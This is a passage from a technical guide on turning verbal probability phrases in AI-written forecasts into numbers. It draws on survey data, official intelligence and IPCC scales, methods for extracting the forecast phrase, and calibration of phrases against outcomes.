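The two samples share 13 phrases, and their medians match for all but "likely" and "probable", which are 5 points higher in the quiz. Some of this agreement comes from rounding, since 86% of the answers in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey ended in 0 or 5. Neither sample represents the general population. The quiz players chose to take part, and at least three-quarters of them spoke English as a first language. Still, the common phrases seem to have typical readings that recur across surveys.

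Individuals read the same word differently. A tenth of quiz players take "likely" to mean 60% or less, and another tenth take it to mean 85% or more. Readings of "realistic possibility" vary most, with a gap of 55 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

Some of the measured spread comes from mistakes. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the middle half of the answers for "almost no chance" runs only from 1% to 5%. Yet *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists a standard deviation of 17 points for the phrase. A few people must have given very high numbers, perhaps because they misread it. In his notes on the quiz data, *CAPphrase*, Kucharski mentions that people may read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and his analysis drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean.

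Some differences in wording carry no information about probability. The quiz also showed players pairs of phrases and asked which one conveyed the higher probability. *How likely is 'likely'?* reports that players chose "likely" over "probable" in only 53% of 473 comparisons. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) had already found the two words synonymous. When a player's own numbers for two phrases differed by less than 5 points, the player's choice between the phrases contradicted those numbers about a quarter of the time.

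### A phrase as a graded range

"Likely" fits 70% well, 60% less well and 20% not at all, but a table with one number per phrase doesn't show this. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues represented these differences with membership functions, which rate how well a phrase describes each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986), Wallsten and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners, discs on which the coloured area represents a probability. People judged which spinner a given phrase described better, and by how much. From these judgments the researchers derived a membership function for each person and phrase, which gives how well the phrase describes each probability. They then asked which of two phrases better described a single spinner, and the functions predicted the answers satisfactorily. Individual differences were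 large but stable, so much of the disagreement between people reflects lasting habits.

A cheaper method needs only three numbers per person. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 809 people for the lowest, best and highest probability that each phrase could mean. If someone answers a, m and b, the membership of a probability p is

- (p − a)/(m − a) between a and m,
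- (b − p)/(b − m) between m and b,
- 0 everywhere else.

A person's lowest, highest and best estimates for a phrase make a triangle that peaks at the best estimate. If someone says that "likely" means 55% to 85%, with a best estimate of 70%, the membership of 70% is 1, that of 60% is (60 − 55)/(70 − 55) = 0.33, and that of 50% is 0. Wintle and colleagues averaged all respondents' triangles for each phrase and put the border between neighbouring phrases where their average curves cross. This divides the whole scale into ranges based on how people use the words.

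A forecasting system that needs one number can take the peak of the triangle or the average of all the probabilities in it, weighted by membership, which is (a + m + b)/3. The two are the same for a symmetrical phrase but differ near the ends of the scale, where there is more room on one side. If "highly likely" means 75% to 98%, with 90% fitting best, the peak is 90% and the weighted average is about 88%. This gap is small compared with the differences in how people interpret the phrase.

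Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal comparison of subjective probabilities*, found that people use very different phrases to express probability, but that phrases with the same rank in two people's vocabularies have similar meanings. If one forecaster's second-strongest phrase is "very likely" and another's is "a good chance", the two probably mean about the same. However, translating by rank requires each forecaster's full vocabulary, and one report on the driving bill contains only one phrase of it.

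### What shifts a reading

The same person can read the same phrase differently in different sentences, partly because of the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens in general. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews experiments in which people gave a phrase a higher number when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. Most bills introduced in the US Congress never become law, so a reader who knows this might take "likely" in a report on the driving bill to mean less than "likely" in a forecast of rain. Weather forecasters learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, but according to *Verbal probabilities*, their readings vary just as much as other people's when the context changes.

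The severity of an event also affects how people interpret probability words. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A plausible reason is that speakers tend to soften bad news out of politeness, and listeners correct for it. Readers might therefore infer a higher probability from a forecast of a disaster than from an identically worded forecast of a minor nuisance.

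Negative wording makes people's probability estimates lower and more varied. Reagan and colleagues found that people placed positive expressions such as "likely" closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for those containing the word "chance". In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 20.7 points, compared with 13.0 for "likely". One explanation is that a positive phrase directs attention to reasons the event might happen, whereas a negative phrase points to its absence without indicating what would happen instead. Another is that people notice events that happen more than events that don't, so they get less practice at judging unlikely ones.

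A program should look up "unlikely" separately and never calculate it as 1 minus "likely". If "likely" is 0.70, subtraction gives 0.30, but "unlikely" was 0.20 in both surveys.

Wording can change a decision even when the probability stays the same. *Verbal probabilities* cites an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose success was "quite uncertain". Other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

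Readers of "possible" fall into two groups. Petridis and colleagues describe one that reads it as close to zero, in the sense of "not ruled out", and another that reads it as close to 50%. Mosteller and Youtz treated the word as an exception for the same reason. Its published averages include 37%, 42% and 46%, which fall between the two readings and so match hardly anyone's. A table should give no number for "possible", and a system that finds it in a report should look for another phrase or ask the forecaster again.

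### Three official meanings of "likely"

Organisations that publish many forecasts have tried to end the confusion by setting official definitions for probability words. The US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), British intelligence assessments use a "probability yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has its own scale.

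| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Midpoint of "likely" | Next phrase up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ICD 203 | 20–45% | 55–80% | 67.5% | "very likely", 80–95% |
| UK yardstick | 25–35% | 55–75% | 65% | "highly likely", 80–90% |
| IPCC | below 33% | above 66% | 83% | "very likely", above 90% |

The American and British midpoints for "likely" are close, but the IPCC's is more than 15 percentage points higher. In log-odds, the British midpoint is 0.62 and the IPCC's is 1.59. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, a forecast at the British midpoint gets a Brier score of 0.42 and one at the IPCC's gets 0.69.

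The IPCC's ranges also overlap. Formally, "likely" covers 66% to 100%, which includes the whole range for "very likely". But a scientist who thought the probability was 95% would presumably write "very likely", so in practice "likely" probably means about 66% to 90%, with a midpoint of 78%. *Verbal probabilities* notes that readers find the overlap confusing.

The American and British scales have a different weakness, because neither has a natural place for "better than even". ICD 203 goes from "roughly even chance" (45–55%) straight to "likely", and the British yardstick leaves a gap between 50% and 55%.

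The British yardstick also differs from ordinary usage in places. It defines "realistic possibility" as 40% to 50%, but the median quiz player read it as 60%. It defines "unlikely" as 25% to 35%, but the quiz median was 20%. An official scale is therefore the right table only for text written to follow it. If a model writes "likely" without being told which scale to use, there is no reason to read the word as the British 65% rather than the IPCC's 83%.

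### Printing the range beside the phrase

An official scale helps readers more when its ranges are printed beside the phrases. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports. In one experiment, people estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Without a guide, 21% of their best estimates fell within the official range. Access to the conversion table made no difference (19%), but printing the range beside the phrase raised the share to 30%.

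In another experiment, Budescu and colleagues compared the range of probabilities that each reader gave with the official range. The average overlap was 18.5% for readers who had a link to the table and 33.6% for readers who had the range in the text. Readers with the link clicked on it only one time in eight. Later experiments in 24 countries also supported putting the numbers next to the words.

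The scores were low even when readers could see the numbers. Readers of the first experiment's sentences put "likely" at 54% on average and "unlikely" at 44%, far closer together than the IPCC intended. The confusing layout may explain part of this. Budescu and colleagues also found that interpretations varied with people's political ideology and beliefs about climate change, so some readers may have adjusted the number to fit their existing views.

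Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with 924 people, using eight sentences from US intelligence reports and the ICD 203 ranges. They measured the overlap between a reader's range and the official range as the part the two share divided by their combined width. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%.

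| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Again, when the guide took some effort to reach, through a link or a pop-up, just under half of people used it even once. Among those who did, overlap rose to 44% with the link and 49% with the pop-up, still well below the figure for the brackets.

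Across the experiments, numbers helped when they were in the text but mostly did not when they were elsewhere, which also fits Mandel and Irwin's results. These findings all concern human readers, but they suggest a simple precaution for forecasting systems, putting the range beside the phrase whenever one agent passes a forecast to another.

### Numbers for the five reports

The starting values for the five invented reports on the driving bill are medians from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey and standard deviations from Sileo and Moens. The survey is small, but it covers all five phrases, including "probably", and its medians are within 5 points of those from the much larger quiz for every phrase that both cover.

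| Phrase | Starting value | Middle half of answers | Standard deviation | Middle half in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.62 to 1.10 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.39 to 2.94 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.41 to 1.10 |
| Better than even | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.20 to 0.41 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.15 | −2.20 to −0.85 |

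Surveying more people would make the medians more precise, but it would not show what a particular author meant. The middle half of the answers is a better guide to that uncertainty.

"Better than even" is the safest of the five. Its literal meaning rules out anything below 0.50, and nine in ten quiz players put it at 0.65 or less. "Likely" looks almost as safe in the survey, but its value depends heavily on context: it averaged 54% among Budescu and colleagues' readers of climate sentences and 73% among Wintle and colleagues' readers of intelligence sentences. The quiz didn't include "probably", but its value for "probable" was 0.75.

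The 0.20 for "unlikely" could be too low. Readers of the intelligence sentences took the word to mean 29% on average, and the American and British scales both put it around 30%. Since this is the only one of the five reports that leans towards no, an error here would matter more than a similar error in another report.

"Highly likely" has the smallest standard deviation but the widest range in log-odds, because that scale stretches near 1. Moving it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 1.56 to the log-odds, while moving "likely" from 0.65 to 0.75 adds only 0.48. Any later step that uses log-odds will therefore be most sensitive to the number assigned to "highly likely". If the bill fails, a forecast of 0.80 has a Brier score of 0.64, and a forecast of 0.95 has 0.90.

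All five values describe what human readers take the words to mean, which may not match how often events described as "likely" actually happen. The five reports also come from an AI, and Petridis and colleagues found that 19 language models put the common phrases in the same order as people do but tended to give them higher numbers.

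## Reading probability phrases in a model's text

A program has to find the right phrase before it can use survey values to turn words such as "unlikely" into a probability. A report on the driving bill may contain a dozen probability phrases, about the bill, the steps towards it, other people's forecasts and the author's own doubts, but usually only one of them expresses the report's forecast.

### Finding the phrase that carries the forecast

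In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) present a widely used method for reading hedges. A judge model breaks each answer into assertions and scores how decisively the wording conveys each one. If an answer calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961", the hedge applies only to the year. Forecasting reports need the same care, plus steps for material that short factual answers rarely contain, such as quoted opinions and conditions.

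1. Fix the event and the deadline. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, point out that an event with no expiry date can never resolve no, because it might still happen.
2. Find the sentence that judges this event. A forecast that the bill will clear a committee, or will pass "eventually", answers a different question.
3. Set aside views that the report only cites, such as those of analysts or the bill's sponsors. They count only if the author adopts them.
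4. Work out the direction. "Likely to fail" puts failure at 0.70 and therefore passage at 0.30, whereas "unlikely to pass" puts passage at 0.20. "Not certain to pass" rules out almost nothing, so it is not a forecast on its own.
5. Keep conditional forecasts conditional. "If the committee approves it, the bill will probably pass" covers only one scenario.
6. Read stacked hedges as one judgment. "I think it will probably pass" is a single forecast, and multiplying a value for "I think" by a value for "probably" would count the doubt twice. If the conclusion disagrees with an earlier paragraph, take the conclusion and save the other phrase for review.
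7. Store the author's confidence in the estimate separately from the estimate.
8. Return "no judgment" if no sentence is left. Recording 0.5 instead would turn silence into a forecast of even chances.

Suppose the fifth report, the one that calls the bill's passage "unlikely", contains this passage:

> Two industry newsletters call passage of the driving bill "highly likely". If Congress attaches it to the year-end spending package, it will probably become law. If the bill fails, its sponsors are certain to try again. Overall, I think the President is unlikely to sign it by 31 January, though I have low confidence in this estimate because negotiators have not published a text.

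| Phrase | What it concerns | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| "highly likely" | The newsletters' view of passage | Sets it aside as a cited opinion |
| "probably" | Passage if Congress attaches the bill to the package | Stores it as a conditional forecast |
| "certain" | Another attempt after a failure | Ignores it, because it concerns a different event |
| "unlikely" | A signature by 31 January | Takes it as the forecast |
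| "low confidence" | The author's estimate | Stores it in its own field |

The forecast is "unlikely", which corresponds to 0.20 in the survey. A program that used the first probability phrase in the text would record 0.90. If the bill fails, the Brier score is 0.04 for the correct reading and 0.81 for the incorrect one.

The conditional forecast can serve as a check. Suppose the report also gives a 20% chance that Congress attaches the bill to the package, and a 5% chance that it becomes law otherwise. With "probably" at 0.70, the overall probability is

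0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18

which fits "unlikely". If the chance of attachment were 60%, the same sum would give 0.44, and the report would be contradicting itself.

The program should not move the 0.20 towards 0.5 to account for the "low confidence", since the author may already have allowed for the missing text. A small change in wording can change which kind of uncertainty a phrase conveys. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people took "I am almost certain" to describe mainly the speaker's knowledge, and "it is almost certain" to describe mainly the chance of the event.

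In a long report, finding hedges is easier than matching each one to the right event. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extract hedges from model answers and checked 300 results by hand. Gemini missed none, and 97% of what it returned was correct. But they had told the answering models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences with more, so their check doesn't cover matching hedges to events.

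They also treated the absence of a hedge as its own category, and a forecasting program should do the same. "The bill will not pass" is a judgment, but recording it as a probability of 0 would be reckless, because models often leave out hedges when they are unsure. The program can record "no hedge, direction no" and assign a probability later. A refusal to answer belongs under "no judgment". In Yona and colleagues' tests, models declined to answer about 1% of questions under a plain prompt and 10% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

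### A lookup table or a reader model

Once the program has the right phrase, it can look up the number in a table or ask a reader model, a second language model that reads the text and returns the probability it expresses. A table gives the same phrase the same number every time, costs nothing to run and can't be influenced by beliefs about the driving bill. However, it fails on phrases it doesn't list, such as "the votes aren't there" or "I wouldn't bet on it". Even the lexicon researchers compiled for *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) covers only common expressions of confidence, as the paper acknowledges.

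One compromise is to look up the nearest phrase. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers to factual questions with varying degrees of confidence, in seven languages. For 560 of these answers, crowdworkers gave a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. Terranova and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting the ratings of answers that the reader had not seen:

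- The nearest-phrase lookup turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the ratings of the most similar answers in the collection. Its average error was 0.075.
- A small language model that they trained to output the rating directly had an average error of 0.152.
- Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model that they also trained on the ratings, had an average error of 0.183.

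An error of 0.183 is larger than the gap between "likely" and "better than even". Terranova and colleagues suspect that the lookup performed best because people use a limited set of hedges and the training set was small. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also supports using methods that need little compute, since a small model trained for the task had a substantially lower error than the language-model readers it was compared with.

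Stronger models can read probability phrases well in easy conditions. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5's readings of 100 answers with their own labels and found a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order. The test was easy because the answers came from a model they had trained to use a fixed list of nine hedges, and their labels followed the same list.

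The prompt matters as well. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) inserted hedges from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey into 300 answers and compared the readers' scores with the survey's averages. The best combination of model and prompt had a correlation of 0.67. The original setup of Yona and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.21, although it had agreed well with the same survey in their own test. A reader that worked in another study therefore needs a fresh test, which can be run with a list of phrases with known survey values.

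For the five driving reports, it is probably best to have a language model find the sentence and the direction, which a table cannot do, and to take the number from the table. The model supplies a number only for phrases that the table lacks, and the program marks those numbers so that someone can check them.

### When the reader has its own opinion

A reader model may have its own estimate of how likely an event is, and that estimate can affect how it reads a phrase about the event. Belem and colleagues began with statements that nobody could check. They told 94 people that a named speaker believed it was, for example, "likely" or "doubtful" that her boss had two pets, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Participants saw 14 phrases in all and answered in steps of 5 points. Ten language models then answered the same questions.

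Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number for that phrase. Someone who always gave the most common answer would score 27.6%, and the average person scored 17.6%.

| Reader | Agreement with people | Average error of its mean readings, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 25.4% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 5.6 |
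| Average person | 17.6% | 8.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1% | 21.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1% | 20.2 |

Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. The models vary less and stay closer to the typical reading, which a pipeline needs, but they don't understand the words better than people do.

Belem and colleagues then repeated the test with trivia, half of it true and half false. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. But the six best models gave the same phrases numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. People's readings changed much less. The gap was largest for "possible", at 49.5 points. In a follow-up with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap, from about 6 points for OLMo 7B to 17 for Llama 3 70B.

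The reader model's task is to recover the probability that the report's author had in mind, so it should not lower its reading of a phrase just because it knows the claim is false. Lowering it would be right if the task were to estimate the probability of the event. If the reader model's opinion of the driving bill is useful, the developer can ask for it separately and count it as a sixth forecast. If that opinion affects the readings instead, a model that expects the bill to fail will lower all five, and averaging them won't remove the shared error.

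A simple remedy is to replace the event with a neutral label after extraction, so that the reader model sees only "I think Event A is unlikely to happen by the deadline". Extraction has to come first because finding the right sentence requires knowing the event. Belem and colleagues did not test this masking. The nearest evidence is their comparison of statements that nobody could check with trivia. All ten models agreed with people better on the uncheckable statements, by 4.3 percentage points on average, while people's own agreement differed by only 0.9.

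When the event is masked, the reader can't allow for how rarely bills pass. That loss seems acceptable because a later step can correct the numbers against actual outcomes, whereas an unmasked reader's opinion is hard to separate out afterwards.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at keeping their own views about an event out of the numbers they assign. Developers can test this by giving their reader model the same sentence several times, changing only the event so that it is obviously true, obviously false or unknowable. If the numbers differ, the event needs to be masked.

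### The numbers models give to the words

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, 2024 preprint, published in npj Complexity in 2026) put 17 phrases into short neutral stories and asked models for the probability. They compared the answers with those of the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 phrases, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely". The two medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

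GPT-3.5 was generally closer to the human survey than GPT-4, the stronger model. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese prompts, the median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both models, and the median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. A system that reads reports in several languages needs a separate check for each language.

Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability phrases without context. The 19 models gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost the same probabilities as people do. They differed most from people on "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% in the human studies. This is another reason not to assign a number to "possible".

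The models' upward shift shows in pairs of opposites. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in the human studies and about 96 in the models. The shift was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, a difference Petridis and colleagues treat as only suggestive. Part of the shift may come from their human averages, which are decades old. In Kucharski's recent quiz, the medians for the two words add up to 95, almost the same as in the models.

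If models do attach higher numbers to these words than people do, a person who reads "unlikely" in a model's report will tend to infer too low a probability. The 0.20 for the fifth driving report could be too low for this reason as well.

Asking a model to explain its number made most models' answers more consistent, but a few went badly wrong. In one trial GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" 90%. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" 1% because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt. Simple tests before use would catch such errors by checking that the model puts "impossible" near 0%, "even chance" near 50% and "certain" near 100%, several times in a row.

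Petridis and colleagues also measured how much information is lost when a model turns a number into a phrase and back. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked the same model in a new query what number the phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the gap between the two numbers.

| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
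| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25, so the last two did worse.

Some error is unavoidable because there are fewer phrases than numbers. If a model uses k phrases that divide the scale evenly, each covers 100/k points. A random number is on average a quarter of that width from the middle of its range, so the minimum average error is 25/k points. GPT-5.4 gave only nine different numbers when it read its phrases back, so its minimum was 2.8 points. Its actual error was 5.0, and the other 2.2 points come from inconsistency between how the model chooses phrases and how it reads them.

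These errors arise even when the same model writes and reads the phrases. If one model writes and another reads, any disagreement about what the phrases mean adds to the error. Even with the best models, converting phrases to numbers adds about 5 points of error that asking directly for a number would avoid.

### Do the words match the model's own uncertainty?

Even a perfect reading recovers only what the words convey. A model could write "unlikely" out of habit, whatever its internal state.

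Yona and colleagues proposed a way to test this on factual questions. They asked a model the same question 20 more times and measured its internal confidence as the share of new answers that did not contradict the first. A judge model scored how decisive the first answer sounded. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between confidence and decisiveness. For example, if a model flatly states that someone was born in 1961 but gives a different year in 8 of the 20 new answers, its confidence is 0.6, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.6.

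The scores were averaged so that every level of confidence counted equally. With this weighting, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, because its confidence averages 0.5 and its decisiveness is always 1.

With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They did not hedge, even when their answers varied between attempts. When the prompt asked them to hedge, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets, and the hedges were still only weakly related to the model's confidence.

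Later work found similar results in more models. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each dataset. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own certainty raised scores by up to 61%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still puts state-of-the-art models at 0.5 to 0.7.

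Training helps more than prompting. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from a model, measured their consistency, and rewrote each answer with a matching hedge, such as "very likely" for a consistency of 80% to 90%. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. One model's score rose from 0.53 to 0.79. For another model, which they tested in more detail, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has the same goal but uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want.

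All of these scores interpret the words as people would, but a model might use them consistently with different meanings. If GPT-5's "perhaps" always meant 90% confidence, a developer could convert it to 90%. Liu and Cohan tested for this consistency in 13 models across 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when it used each hedge, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

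GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 within the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were off by less, 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its hedges all stood for nearly the same confidence, which makes them easy to predict and not very informative.

Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets. But when Liu and Cohan removed the sentences with no hedge, the rankings became less consistent for most models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Much of the apparent order had come from the difference between hedging and not hedging. So whether a model hedges carries some information, but its choice between "probably" and "likely" may carry little.

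Terranova and colleagues compared hedges with other ways of measuring a model's confidence, using 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and stated percentages. This is the strongest evidence against always asking for a number, but it applies to answer confidence in fairly small models, and the hedges were still poorly calibrated. Replacing the automatic reading of the hedges with the human ratings barely changed the calibration error (0.49 against 0.48), so the error came from the models' choice of words.

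A model's stated confidence may also measure something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In most cases the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities showed no such consistent difference. The study used rating scales rather than free prose, but the result is another reason to keep "low confidence in this estimate" out of the arithmetic until there is evidence that the phrase predicts errors.

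Most of this research measures a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often its answers agree, which has the same weakness as sampling yes/no forecasts. A model that gives the driving bill a 20% chance might write "unlikely" every time. The method would then score the model as completely confident and penalize it for hedging, even though "unlikely" is the right word for a 20% chance.

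Forecasting developers can run a more relevant test by having the model state both a phrase and a percentage on a few hundred questions and checking which percentages it pairs with "unlikely". Liu and Cohan's results suggest using the same kind of questions the system will face, since the percentage that fits "unlikely" in sports forecasts may be wrong for legislation.

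## Fitting the numbers to what actually happened

When a model calls an event "likely", a forecasting system can turn the word into a number in several ways. It can use the probability that human readers take the word to mean, which is 0.70 to 0.75 in surveys. It can use the probability that the model gives when asked to define the word, which for GPT-4 differed from the human median by 15 points. Or it can use how often events the model called "likely" happened, which can only come from a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

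A forecasting system should convert a word such as "likely" to the share of events given that word that actually happened. Any other number raises its average Brier score on those events by the square of the difference. If 82.5% of "likely" events happen and the system converts "likely" to 0.70, the score rises by 0.125² = 0.016. That is more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini in the results of Bosse and colleagues.

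*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared all three kinds of number, although for answers to factual questions, not forecasts. Three models answered science questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and chose a phrase for how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers first gave the phrases the meanings from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, then switched to 12 phrases whose meanings GPT-4o had written. Finally, they used half of the questions to adjust the numbers to how often the answers were correct, and tested the result on the other half. The table gives Brier scores. The last column, r(1 − r), is the score for stating the model's overall accuracy, r, every time.

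| Model | Questions | Survey meanings | GPT-4o's meanings | Fitted to outcomes | Overall accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciQ | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SciQ | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TruthfulQA | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
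| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The fitted numbers scored best in every row, and the survey numbers scored worst. Some of the gap between the two middle columns may be due to the survey and GPT-4o's list containing different phrases. The fitted scores come from a separate run with a slightly different scoring method, but the unfitted scores in that run were almost the same as in the table.

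Most of the improvement on TruthfulQA came from learning that the models were wrong about two-thirds of the time. The phrases added only a further 0.01 to 0.03, as the last column shows.

### Counting outcomes, phrase by phrase

The simplest way to fit a table is to give each phrase the share of events that happened among past questions where the model used it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, did this with seven models and seven sets of questions, counting correct answers instead of events. On new questions from the same set, the resulting numbers had an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 16.6 points when the same models stated their confidence as a number. GPT-4o was the only model whose stated numbers had a lower error.

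Counting works poorly for rare phrases. If a model has written "better than even" three times and all three events happened, the count gives a probability of 1. If the model uses the phrase again and the event does not happen, that forecast gets the worst possible Brier score and an infinite logarithmic penalty. Liu and colleagues dropped phrases that appeared fewer than ten times from most of their analysis, but a forecasting system has to return a number for every report.

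A better solution is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate from a few cases towards a value that was reasonable before anyone saw them. Here that value is the human one. If a phrase appeared n times, k of the events happened, the human table gives h, and the developer decides that the human table is worth w cases, the fitted value is

(k + w × h) / (n + w)

Suppose a model has used "likely" on 40 questions and 33 of the events happened, a raw share of 0.825. If the human table puts "likely" at 0.70 and that value gets a weight of 20 cases, it contributes 14 imaginary events out of 20, and the fitted value is (33 + 14)/60 = 0.78. The table shows two more invented records with the same weight.

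| Phrase | Times used | Events that happened | Raw share | Human value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than even | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Likely | 40 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Unlikely | 200 | 58 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Three cases barely move "better than even" from its human value, while 200 cases almost completely override the human value for "unlikely".

The weight reflects how far the developer expects the model to differ from people. A weight of 20 around 0.70 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 points, which means the developer believes the true share for "likely" is probably between 0.60 and 0.80. That weight may be too high. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the accuracy behind a given phrase varied between question sets with a standard deviation of about 23% of its average, which would be 16 points for a value of 0.70. A spread that wide implies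 a weight of about 7, which would put "likely" at 0.81 instead of 0.78. The choice of weight matters a great deal after three cases but little after 40. Developers can choose one by testing several on questions they kept out of the fit.

The cases also need to be separate questions. Forecasts from five models that the same bill is "likely" to pass provide only one outcome, and twenty questions about one election count as far fewer than twenty cases.

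### VOCAL

Duan and colleagues developed a more elaborate version of this idea, called VOCAL, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. VOCAL starts from a model's answers, the hedges in them and a record of which answers were correct. It then searches for the number c for each phrase that minimizes the average of

−z ln c − (1 − z) ln(1 − c)

where z is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. This is the logarithmic score with its sign flipped. For a phrase that appears alone in n answers, k of them correct, the minimum is at c = k/n, so without further additions VOCAL would give the same result as counting.

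One addition averages the numbers when an answer contains several hedges. This can go wrong when two hedges express the same doubt. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered that looking into sunlight can trigger a sneeze, but it hedged with both "not completely confident" and "I think", and VOCAL gave the answer a low score.

The other addition deals with rare phrases. VOCAL adds a penalty whenever two similar phrases have different numbers:

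γ × Σ W (c₁ − c₂)²

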